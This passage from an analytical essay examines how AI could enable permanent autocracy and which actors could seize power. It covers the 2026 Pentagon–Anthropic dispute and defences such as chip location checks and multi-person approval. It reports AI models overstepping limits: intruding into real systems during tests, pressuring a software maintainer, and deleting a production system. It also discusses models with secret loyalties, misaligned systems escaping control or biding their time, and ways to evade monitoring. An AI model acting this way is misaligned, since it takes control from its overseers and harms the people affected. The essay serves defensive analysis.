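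The regime would also need AI systems that pursued the ruler's goals, so that it no longer depended on human supporters who might waver. That would require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think a ruler would face an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough and a regime that had banned competing systems could use slow and expensive methods to check its own.

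The AI systems serving the regime must also keep the same goals as they learn. The regime could regularly reset them to a version it had already tested, and have less experienced copies check the work of those that had learned more. If an argument or discovery kept changing the systems' goals, the regime could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme, it could stop all research in philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that no question arose that the original system could not answer.

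Finally, the regime would have to stop everyone else from overthrowing it. Here the argument assumes the regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then watch people closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for other planets.

The regime would also no longer face a succession problem, because AI systems do not grow old and medicine might even keep the ruler alive. A usurper could start without a finished plan for permanent rule, first securing enough stability for a few decades and then using that time to prepare for the next few centuries.

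Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that information could be preserved and a dominant regime defended. They are less confident that AI servants could be created whose goals never drift. They know of no convincing objection to that possibility, but cannot show that they have considered every way it could go wrong.

#### Errors that copies share

The regime's best protection against errors is to ask many copies of its AI and follow the majority. If each copy independently makes a serious mistake 1 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote of five about once in 100,000.

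But copies of the same system share their training, so a misunderstanding in one is likely to be in all of them. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw that affects every copy, adding copies cannot bring the risk below 0.1 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving copies different experiences and explaining each problem to them in different ways, which would uncover some shared mistakes. This would not help much if the system had misunderstood the ruler from the start.

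A regime run by nearly identical machines would also be vulnerable to the same attack everywhere. Human officials are unreliable in many different ways, but no single piece of software can disable them all. Finnveden and colleagues see this shared vulnerability as the main uncertainty in defending a dominant regime, since a weakness that would cause local trouble today might cause a worldwide failure in a centralised world.

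#### Hardware that wears out

Error correction protects information, but the hardware that stores it still fails. If a tenth of a regime's working chips failed each year and it could not replace them, 35 per cent would be left after ten years and about half a per cent after fifty. Permanent rule by AI therefore requires continued production of chips and of the electricity, minerals and machinery needed to make them.

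Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI workers would supply all this, which is reasonable for a regime that controls the whole world. It is less reasonable for a ruler of one country, because no country has the entire supply chain for advanced chips. The same chokepoints that might help a usurper take power could later leave the usurper without parts for its machines. The regime could produce simpler chips itself, but its AI would then be weaker than its neighbours'.

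#### The cost of watching everyone

Surveillance would be another large expense. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together perform about as many operations as a human brain, or more. At that price, one AI watcher working around the clock would cost $87,600 a year, and watching 8 billion people would cost

8 × 10⁹ × $87,600 ≈ $700 trillion a year,

or roughly six times the output of the world economy.

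Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After ten years at the slow end, the bill would be about $117 trillion, still about the world's entire output. At the fast end, it would be a little over $2 trillion, or about 2 per cent of output. A regime would hardly need to watch everyone so closely, though, and watching only those with the skills or equipment to build dangerous weapons would cost far less.

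#### Rivals that have not been defeated

The argument depends most on the assumption of uncontested dominance, which is also the assumption that the sceptics' evidence addresses. Many of the methods that would keep a regime stable would also slow it down. Resetting AI systems discards what they have learned, checking every decision several times uses chips needed for other tasks, and banning new ideas stops research altogether. A regime without rivals could accept these losses indefinitely, but one with rivals would fall behind them, perhaps within months if open and competing models kept improving at their present pace.

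Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. AI servants might not lose faith like this, but the ruler, any human allies, and the foreign suppliers the regime still depended on might.

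World dominance could come about by agreement instead of conquest. If most of the world's powers set up a common institution and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could last for millions of years. They add that AI might make such agreements easier, since rivals who distrust one another could jointly build a system that enforced their compromise. Permanence is not bad in itself, since such a regime could protect democracy or basic rights, but the danger is that a few people would choose what to make permanent.

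#### How long autocracies have lasted

No past regime has lasted nearly as long as the periods that lock-in theorists discuss. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich that ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Barbara Geddes found in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. The longest-lived one-party states, such as the Soviet Union and North Korea, have lasted between 70 and 80 years. Some royal families have ruled for longer, such as Oman's, which has been in power since the eighteenth century.

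Removing the succession problem would probably prolong regimes less than people expect. Anders Sandberg's analysis, which Finnveden and colleagues mention, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz likewise find that regimes usually survive a ruler's death in office. But Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. Both can be right, since the Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao died in 1976 but abandoned much of what he stood for within a few years. A machine that preserved a ruler's goals would affect what a regime did more than whether it survived.

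To last much longer, a regime would have to remove nearly every threat. A regime that lasts 15 years on average has about a 1 in 15 (6.7 per cent) chance of ending in any given year. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the annual risk would have to be about 0.07 per cent, roughly a hundredth as high. If AI eliminated coups, revolts and succession crises but left a 1 per cent annual risk of defeat by a foreign power, the regime would still last only 100 years on average.

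Finnveden and colleagues object that past instability is weak evidence about the future, because every earlier regime depended on human supporters and almost every one had foreign rivals. The objection is fair, so history cannot rule out a permanent regime, but there is also very little evidence that one would work. No government has run even one ministry for a decade with AI systems that nobody could replace or overrule, so the failures particular to such a regime are still unknown. The argument that a regime could entrench itself for a century needs far less than the full argument for lock-in, and a century is longer than almost anyone lives.

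## What a state, a firm and a misaligned system would each still lack

Any actor trying to seize power would start with some of what it needs. A head of government already commands an army, an AI company has models, and a misaligned system is itself a model. Each would have to get the rest from other people, who might be able to refuse.

The table covers the three actors best placed to succeed: the head of government of a country with leading AI companies (such as the United States), one of those companies, and a misaligned system as capable as the best models. "Obtainable" means the actor could buy the thing or compel someone to supply it. "Physical upkeep" means generating power, making chips and repairing machines.

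| | Hubs | AI inputs | Armed force and administration | Strongest models | Legal authority | Physical upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head of government** | Held | Obtainable | Held | Obtainable | Held | Obtainable |
| **AI company** | Lacking | Obtainable | Lacking | Held | Lacking | Obtainable |
| **Misaligned system** | Lacking | Obtainable | Lacking | Held | Lacking | Lacking |

Most heads of government are in a much weaker position than this. The leader of a small country usually governs no important hub and relies on foreign chips and on models that foreign companies choose to sell or release. Some companies are better placed, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft run large parts of the world's cloud computing, and SpaceX runs Starlink.

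A leader also has less control than "held" suggests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to change goals when necessary, a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and subordinates whose own goals are close enough to the leader's. A president who plans to stay in office illegally is most likely to fail on the last of these, because the people in the army, the tax office and the courts may not share the plan. A company would run out of capacity sooner, because it has no means of resisting the police.

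### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government and Anthropic came into dispute over how the government could use the company's model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time these limits caused no trouble. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

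In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make the company supply it without restrictions.

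Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

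| | Court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The president's order, the contractor ban and a designation under a military procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked all three | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
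| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had not first given the company a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's emails weakened its case. On 4 March, two days after writing a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, a senior official told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had also retreated from Hegseth's contractor ban by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

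The Washington court considered a narrower question and was more willing to trust the military. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to fail at tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, one of the two majority judges had called AI a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But every company's models are black boxes, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. If the ruling stands, a future administration could probably exclude almost any AI supplier it no longer trusted.

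The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now, but the ruling may not stand. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

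### What each side could and could not do

The government could dismiss Anthropic as a supplier, but it did not get the company to change its terms. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude about seven months after the president ordered agencies to stop using it. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, software that every US combatant command uses to handle data and plan operations. Guests on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* thought American forces were probably still using Claude against Iran days after the order.

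Seven months is short for something so deeply embedded, and the main reason is that the Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that many other companies had never raised such objections, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, switching would have meant accepting much weaker AI. The government might then have offered better terms or tried harder to compel the company.

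A hint of this came in April, when Anthropic was giving only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. White House officials discussed working with the company on the model while government lawyers were defending the designation. The National Security Agency and NASA began using the model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Having the best model did not win back Anthropic's contract, but it gave parts of the government a reason to keep talking to the company.

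The government never used the Defense Production Act to force a company to supply a model on terms the company rejected, so nobody knows whether a court would have allowed it. Compelling a company to hand over an existing model would be much easier than compelling it to train a new one. Training depends on engineers, who can resign or do the work badly, and a government in a hurry might not be able to tell bad work from good.

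Once the Pentagon had Claude, Anthropic could not see what the military asked it, alter it or shut it down. The company's two restrictions were promises in a contract. Musk could refuse Ukraine satellite coverage in the middle of a war because Starlink depends on a network that SpaceX runs, but an AI company that has delivered a model to a government's own systems can only withhold the next one. A leader who already had a good enough model could therefore ignore the company's objections for months, perhaps until the coup was over.

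A company could also influence a model before delivery, which worried the Washington judges. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. But tests may miss a secret loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger found with their small models, so the worry has some basis. Lin objected that the government had produced no evidence that Anthropic would do this.

Anthropic kept its restrictions and most of its business, though it might have done much worse without the courts. Before Lin blocked the measures in March, more than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about them. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 and between half and all of its income from Pentagon-connected customers. But in April the Washington judges described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained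 risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A company that defied a president survived largely because another part of the same state protected it. Governments in Hungary and Venezuela took over their highest courts early, and a leader who had done that could have carried out Hegseth's original threat in full. The dispute is therefore reassuring about the United States in 2026, but much less so about a country whose government already controls the courts.

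Whether a company should have this power is a separate question. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This argument is strong when an elected government is acting within the law, since Amodei is unelected, but weaker when the law is out of date. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, so a promise to do only what is lawful would still permit a great deal. A company that can obstruct a lawful government can also obstruct a president planning a coup, and it is hard to see how a company could have only one of these powers.

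### What a company would have to get from others

An AI company has the strongest models and can buy most of what it needs to run them, but only if suppliers are willing to sell and the government lets them. Its data centres are large buildings at known addresses, and officials can delay the land, planning permission and grid connections they need.

A government can also delay a company's products. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's newest Claude models for several weeks because of cybersecurity concerns, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic, one of the most capable AI companies in the world, had no comparable way to delay the government's actions.

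The most important things a firm would lack are force and legal authority. Without them, it cannot arrest its opponents, collect taxes or even protect its own buildings from the police. A company can hire lobbyists and security guards, and a very rich one might buy a good deal of political loyalty, but companies have rarely been able to buy an army that would fight the state for them. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own soldiers, but it did so under a charter from the British government, which took over the company's territories in 1858.

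A company trying to take over would therefore need to work through a government, build weapons in secret, or gain control of someone else's weapons. The last option depends on how much of the armed forces computers already control. At present, a company with highly capable AI but no allies in government would probably lose a confrontation with the state within days, because its staff would face prison if they sided with the company.

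### What a misaligned system would have to get from people

A misaligned system starts with no legal standing. It cannot own a building or enforce a contract, and no official has a duty to obey it. It would have to act through people who have that standing, whether or not they know that they are helping it.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which such a system might get out of control. In one, an AI agent escapes from where its developers put it and acquires resources on its own. In the other, an institution deploys the agent legitimately, and the agent gradually goes beyond what the institution intended. Bollinger and colleagues think existing systems have not fully shown the abilities needed for an escape, although they are getting close. The second route needs no new abilities, and the agent doesn't have to break in because the institution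 has already supplied the computers and permissions.

An escaped system would still need compute whenever it reasoned. Bollinger and colleagues say that this computation must run through a small number of cloud providers. That is roughly true of the largest models but not in general, because people can run open-weight models on their own machines. An escaped system might have to choose between reasoning well on rented chips, where the owner could cut it off, and reasoning less well on smaller machines that were harder to find. If one cloud company cut it off, it might find another, which is why the table marks AI inputs as obtainable.

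According to Bollinger and colleagues, there had been no confirmed case of an AI system operating outside human control in the real world by June 2026. Several incidents later that summer showed that models could reach real targets during tests. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

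The models had reached other people's computers and, in the British test, a real person. None of the cases involved control of a power station, a chip factory or an army. Anthropic concluded that its models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. The incidents are therefore good evidence that models can get into outside systems, but only weak evidence of what a model with its own plans would do next. Getting in is probably easier than keeping control, which would also require the system to survive discovery by people who could unplug it.

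People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix. It decided the quickest fix was to delete the working system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. During the outage Amazon could not do what it wanted, but the agent gained nothing it could use. Chin and colleagues argue that such disruption can take control away from people even if the AI is far less capable than they are. An AI could therefore do great damage to a country long before it could rule one.

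### When machines could keep themselves running

A system that got rid of the people around it, or provoked them into walking out, would first run out of electricity. A data centre's backup generators typically have enough fuel for a day or a few days. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more without refuelling, but it needs trained operators throughout. Solar panels last for decades with little attention, but the equipment that connects them to a data centre does not. Chips would last longer than any fuel supply, but somebody would have to keep the power and cooling running. Making new chips would be far harder, because a self-sufficient AI would have to run the whole international supply chain, including its mines, ships and chemical plants, or build a simpler one.

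Estimates of when machines could do all this vary widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. The two dates should have been close, because occupations are made up of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view, and they answered before three years of very fast progress. Self-sufficiency would not require machines to do every job, since some, such as hairdressing, are not needed to make chips. But it would require enough working robots, which the survey did not ask about.

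A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that the necessary mines, power plants and factories need the work of 50 million people, and that 100,000 robots as capable as people exist when AI first becomes able to run everything. The robots would have to multiply 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings:

100,000 × 2⁹ = 51.2 million.

If the number of robots doubled every year, close to Forethought's early estimate for the growth of an automated economy, this would take nine years. If it doubled every three years it would take 27, and if it doubled every month it would take nine months. The time needed depends more on the doubling time than on the starting assumptions. For example, if each robot worked three shifts a day and replaced three people, that would save fewer than two doublings. Nobody can measure the doubling time yet because no robots can build more robots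 without people.

Human workers would do most of the building during those years, so they would have leverage over a misaligned system, but only if they knew they needed to use it. A system that behaved well until the robots were ready could pay people to build their own replacements. It might also gain power earlier by threatening people instead of replacing them. It would then face the same difficulty as a human dictator, who needs frightened workers to do skilled jobs properly and cannot watch all of them at once.

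### Combinations of actors

The gaps in the table are less reassuring if actors work together, because a head of government and a misaligned system would between them lack nothing. The leader has force, legal authority and access to workers, and the system has a model's abilities. A misaligned system that wanted power might do better to help an ambitious leader than to fight every government at once, and the leader would have no reason to suspect it while its advice kept working.

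The leader might not notice when the system began to serve its own ends. Bollinger and colleagues found that people check AI agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. A leader who relies on obedient AI systems might be especially prone to this. He could keep control of symbolic matters, such as monuments and slogans, while the system decided what information reached him and who commanded the army.

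A usurper who keeps people able to check the AI risks a mutiny, because those people can also refuse orders. If he dismisses them, his own AI systems may replace him. Using several systems from different developers would help only if they did not share a flaw and had no reason to cooperate with each other. The danger of being replaced should give even a selfish ruler some reason to move slowly. But people planning a coup tend to worry more about being arrested soon, so they might accept a system that could betray them in five years.

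In an alliance between a government and an AI company, the company supplies the models, and the government supplies force, legal authority and contracts. This requires no exotic technology and no betrayal. The 2026 dispute shows that a company can refuse such an arrangement, but that refusing may achieve little if a competitor accepts. Anthropic lost the work, and the Pentagon got its AI from other companies. Each company might reason that the government will get what it wants anyway, so it may as well be paid. Clayton and colleagues found the same weakness in firms that a powerful country threatens one at a time.

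Companies can make refusal less risky by supporting one another. Thirty-eight people who worked at major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in California, and trade associations of government contractors warned the court that their members feared the same treatment. Neither group could stop the Pentagon from changing suppliers, but they may have made it harder for the government to portray Anthropic as uniquely dangerous. A president who needed several companies at once would have to give such support more weight.

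The government would soon be the stronger partner, because it can change suppliers in several months, as the Pentagon nearly has, whereas a company cannot move its data centres to another country in that time. The company would become stronger only if its models were far ahead of its competitors' and the government had already handed much of its army and administration over to those models. The government would then depend on the company for every update, and an executive could gain power without commanding any soldiers.

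## Which chokepoints can be watched and defended

A leader and an AI company working together would have nearly everything they needed to seize and keep control, so defenders cannot rely on the gaps in any one actor's power. Somebody has to notice an attempt in time, and somebody who isn't part of it needs the authority to stop it. The table covers the same five questions for each group of chokepoints, starting with the group that looks easiest to defend.

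| | What would show an attempt | Who could see it | Warning | Who could act | How the defence could fail or do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed force and administration** | Orders for robots or software that answer to one office | Legislators, auditors, officers, suppliers | Years for a large force, perhaps none for a software change | Legislatures, courts, officers who refuse | The leader picks the people who approve orders; divided forces fight each other |
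| **Hubs** | New licence rules, late shipments, cut-offs of single firms or people | Traders, banks, customs offices | Often none, but stockpiles buy months | Target governments, courts, legislatures | Stocks run out; courts rule too late; precautions start new trade conflicts |
| **Compute** | Chip orders, building work, grid connections, missing chips | Suppliers, power companies, satellite operators | A year or more for a new site, none for a new use | Mostly the executive | The watchers may work for the usurper, or use the system against rivals |
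| **Models** | Unexplained training runs, missing safeguards, odd use of chips | A few staff, auditors with inside access | Perhaps weeks, or none | Boards, regulators, courts | Auditors miss a loyalty; executives dismiss the people who would notice |

This ranking gives most weight to whether anyone outside the executive can act, because a head of government starts with more of what a usurper needs than a company or an AI system does. Compute therefore ranks third, even though it is the easiest of the four to observe. Close government monitoring of compute might still be the best defence against a company or an escaped AI system.

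### Armed force and administration

Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for the precautions that rulers take against their own soldiers. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) examined Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers gave sensitive commands to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another. The second army needed only enough strength to hold out around the capital until other units saw that the coup might fail, not enough to win a war.

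Drawing on data from 110 countries, Erica De Bruin warns that divided forces can provoke coups as well as defeat them. Rulers who divide their forces don't face fewer coup attempts, and the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new force. A divided army can also turn a failed coup into a civil war. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how measures to prevent coups can weaken an army in war. Iraq fought badly against Iran in the early 1980s partly because Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty and restricted their training, and it fought much better once he relaxed these practices.

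A democracy cannot simply copy these rulers, because it also has to protect its constitution from whoever leads the government. Putting a president's cousin in charge of the robot guard would threaten that constitution. Dividing control is still useful, and Davidson and colleagues propose that no one person should be able to direct enough automated force to stage a coup. An army could keep the existing chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines, so that a general would still need human subordinates to agree. Or it could require several people to approve any order for a large group of machines to act together, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

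Requiring several people to approve orders can slow lawful ones, but it doesn't have to. Suppose each official has a 5 per cent chance of joining a plot and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a plot gets approval | Chance that a lawful order gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring two out of three officials to agree is better on both counts than relying on a single commander. The percentages are invented, and they assume that the officials decide independently. A president who appointed all three could choose people who would agree with him, so different institutions would have to appoint them. Such a rule can also easily leave out the person at the top, as it does in American nuclear forces. Launch crews work in pairs so that nobody can fire a missile alone, but the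 president needs no one's consent to order a launch.

Buying machines from several suppliers would limit the damage from a secret loyalty in one company's products. Davidson and colleagues add that this would achieve little if all the suppliers built their systems with the same company's AI. A defence ministry would therefore have to ask which company's AI its suppliers used, which weapons buyers have rarely needed to know.

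Military AI that put the law above its orders would still have to decide disputed cases. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a simpler rule, under which fully autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens at home. Only human soldiers would deal with a revolt, but the machines could still fight foreign invaders. A machine could follow this rule without working out who the lawful president was. But it would need to tell citizens from invaders, and a usurper would have a strong motive to describe protesters as foreign agents. Independent testers would have to test the weapons on a very wide range of such cases before the army used them.

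Armed force ranks first mainly because there is still time to make these rules. Few units are automated, and a large robot army would need factories, depots and years of spending that legislators have to approve. Davidson and colleagues want inspectors to judge a factory by what it could make, since a plant for delivery drones might quickly switch to armed ones. Software is the weak point because an update could change overnight whom the machines obey. Inspectors would need to check the code as well as count the robots. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no limit on how many one person may command.

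Civil administration leaves more of a paper trail. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in intelligence, security and AI and listed 12 observable signs that people are losing control of AI systems. They rate procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to monitor and moderately useful, since these show an institution handing more of its work to AI. An auditor would still have to watch officials to find out whether they read what the AI produced before signing it, because the records would not show this.

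### Hubs

Stockpiles and spare routes protect people even if nobody sees a cut-off coming. At an assumed price of $1,000 a kilogram, a reserve of gallium as large as the world's whole output in 2025 would cost

909,000 kg × $1,000 = $909 million,

which is affordable for a large government. A reserve of advanced chips would cost far more and would be out of date within a few years.

A reserve only buys time to find another supplier. Teer argues that grants, government shareholdings and advance purchase agreements are necessary but not enough, because China dominates so many materials that governments cannot deal with them one at a time. He wants the United States and its allies to align their tariffs and procurement rules, which would weaken China's chokepoint by giving manufacturers a lasting reason to buy from refiners elsewhere. He also wants them to threaten joint restrictions on China's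 access to their markets and chip technology. That threat would use the allies' own chokepoints against China, which could contribute to the arms race that Farrell, Newman and Tan describe.

Competition law can do little about the most concentrated inputs because, as *Artificial Intelligence* points out, they are mostly under foreign or state control, beyond the reach of any one country's competition authority. Paying for refineries elsewhere would help more.

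None of this protects people from their own government, which could freeze their accounts even if it had a large stockpile of gallium. For that they depend on legal limits, which tend to work slowly, so a usurper could do a lot before a court ruled. Canada froze protesters' bank accounts in February 2022, and a federal court ruled nearly two years later that the government had been wrong to invoke emergency powers. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law, about a year after he imposed the first of them.

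Fishman wants Congress to limit the president's use of sanctions in advance. American law already restricts sanctions on food, medicine and informational materials. Fishman would add other "sanctions-free" zones, sectors that a president could not use as a weapon without congressional approval. He would put a similar limit on sanctions against treaty allies. By his count, every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before. Trump has sanctioned a Brazilian supreme court judge for prosecuting a former president, and in March he threatened to cut off all trade with Spain.

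Fishman wants to preserve American leverage by using it less carelessly, but his proposal would also make some abuses harder. If Congress put cloud computing and payments on the list, a bank or technology company could cite the law when it refused an order to cut off a foreign court. Frightened executives might still comply, but if a company did refuse, judges could settle the dispute faster than if they had to decide whether an emergency was real.

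### Compute

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 megawatts,

about as much as a small city. The local power company has to agree to supply it, and satellites can photograph the construction. Epoch AI combines such pictures with building permits to estimate the capacity of the largest sites, partly from their cooling equipment. Outsiders can often see a new data centre a year or more before it opens.

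They cannot see what the chips are doing. If someone secretly took over 1 per cent of that site, the electricity bill would hardly change, because the chips would be running anyway. Reporting rules could partly fill this gap if they covered who uses the chips. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but energy use doesn't reveal who their customers are.

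#### Finding chips that have moved

American policy concentrates on smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, since researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of them can divert the shipment.

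Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of checking where a chip is and found that only physical inspections and "ping" checks were at once verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite navigation does not meet all four criteria because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to reach inside a data centre.

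In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

150 × t kilometres.

A chip in Kuala Lumpur should respond to a server in the same city within a few milliseconds. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

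The method depends on the right chip responding. Chips prove their identity with secret keys, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract those keys. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

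CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which inspections caught more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results. CSET's full report, *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), concludes that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. At best, the checks are accurate to about 20 miles, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

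Location checks were still not compulsory in early December. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad, and would let it choose between inspections, company statements and location pings. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" inspections and gives the department up to a year to act, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer with no legal training. Inspections are much less useful if the operator knows when they will happen.

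The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its own tracking software. Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers about 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China.

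All of this would help against a foreign government or a company that was secretly building up computing power, but it would do very little against a president or chief executive whose chips were where they were supposed to be. Congress is also mostly worried about sales that should not happen. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block licences for some advanced-chip exports. None of the measures that Faisal describes would let Congress stop a president from cutting off chips to someone who should have them.

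An escaped AI system would leave different traces. Bollinger and colleagues consider network traffic to the big cloud providers the most reliable sign. However, the providers hold most of the relevant records, and it is other organisations that are currently looking for such systems.

### Models

The chief executive of an AI company could try to make its model loyal to himself without buying or moving any chips. Only people inside the company would have much chance of noticing, and AI may soon replace many of them.

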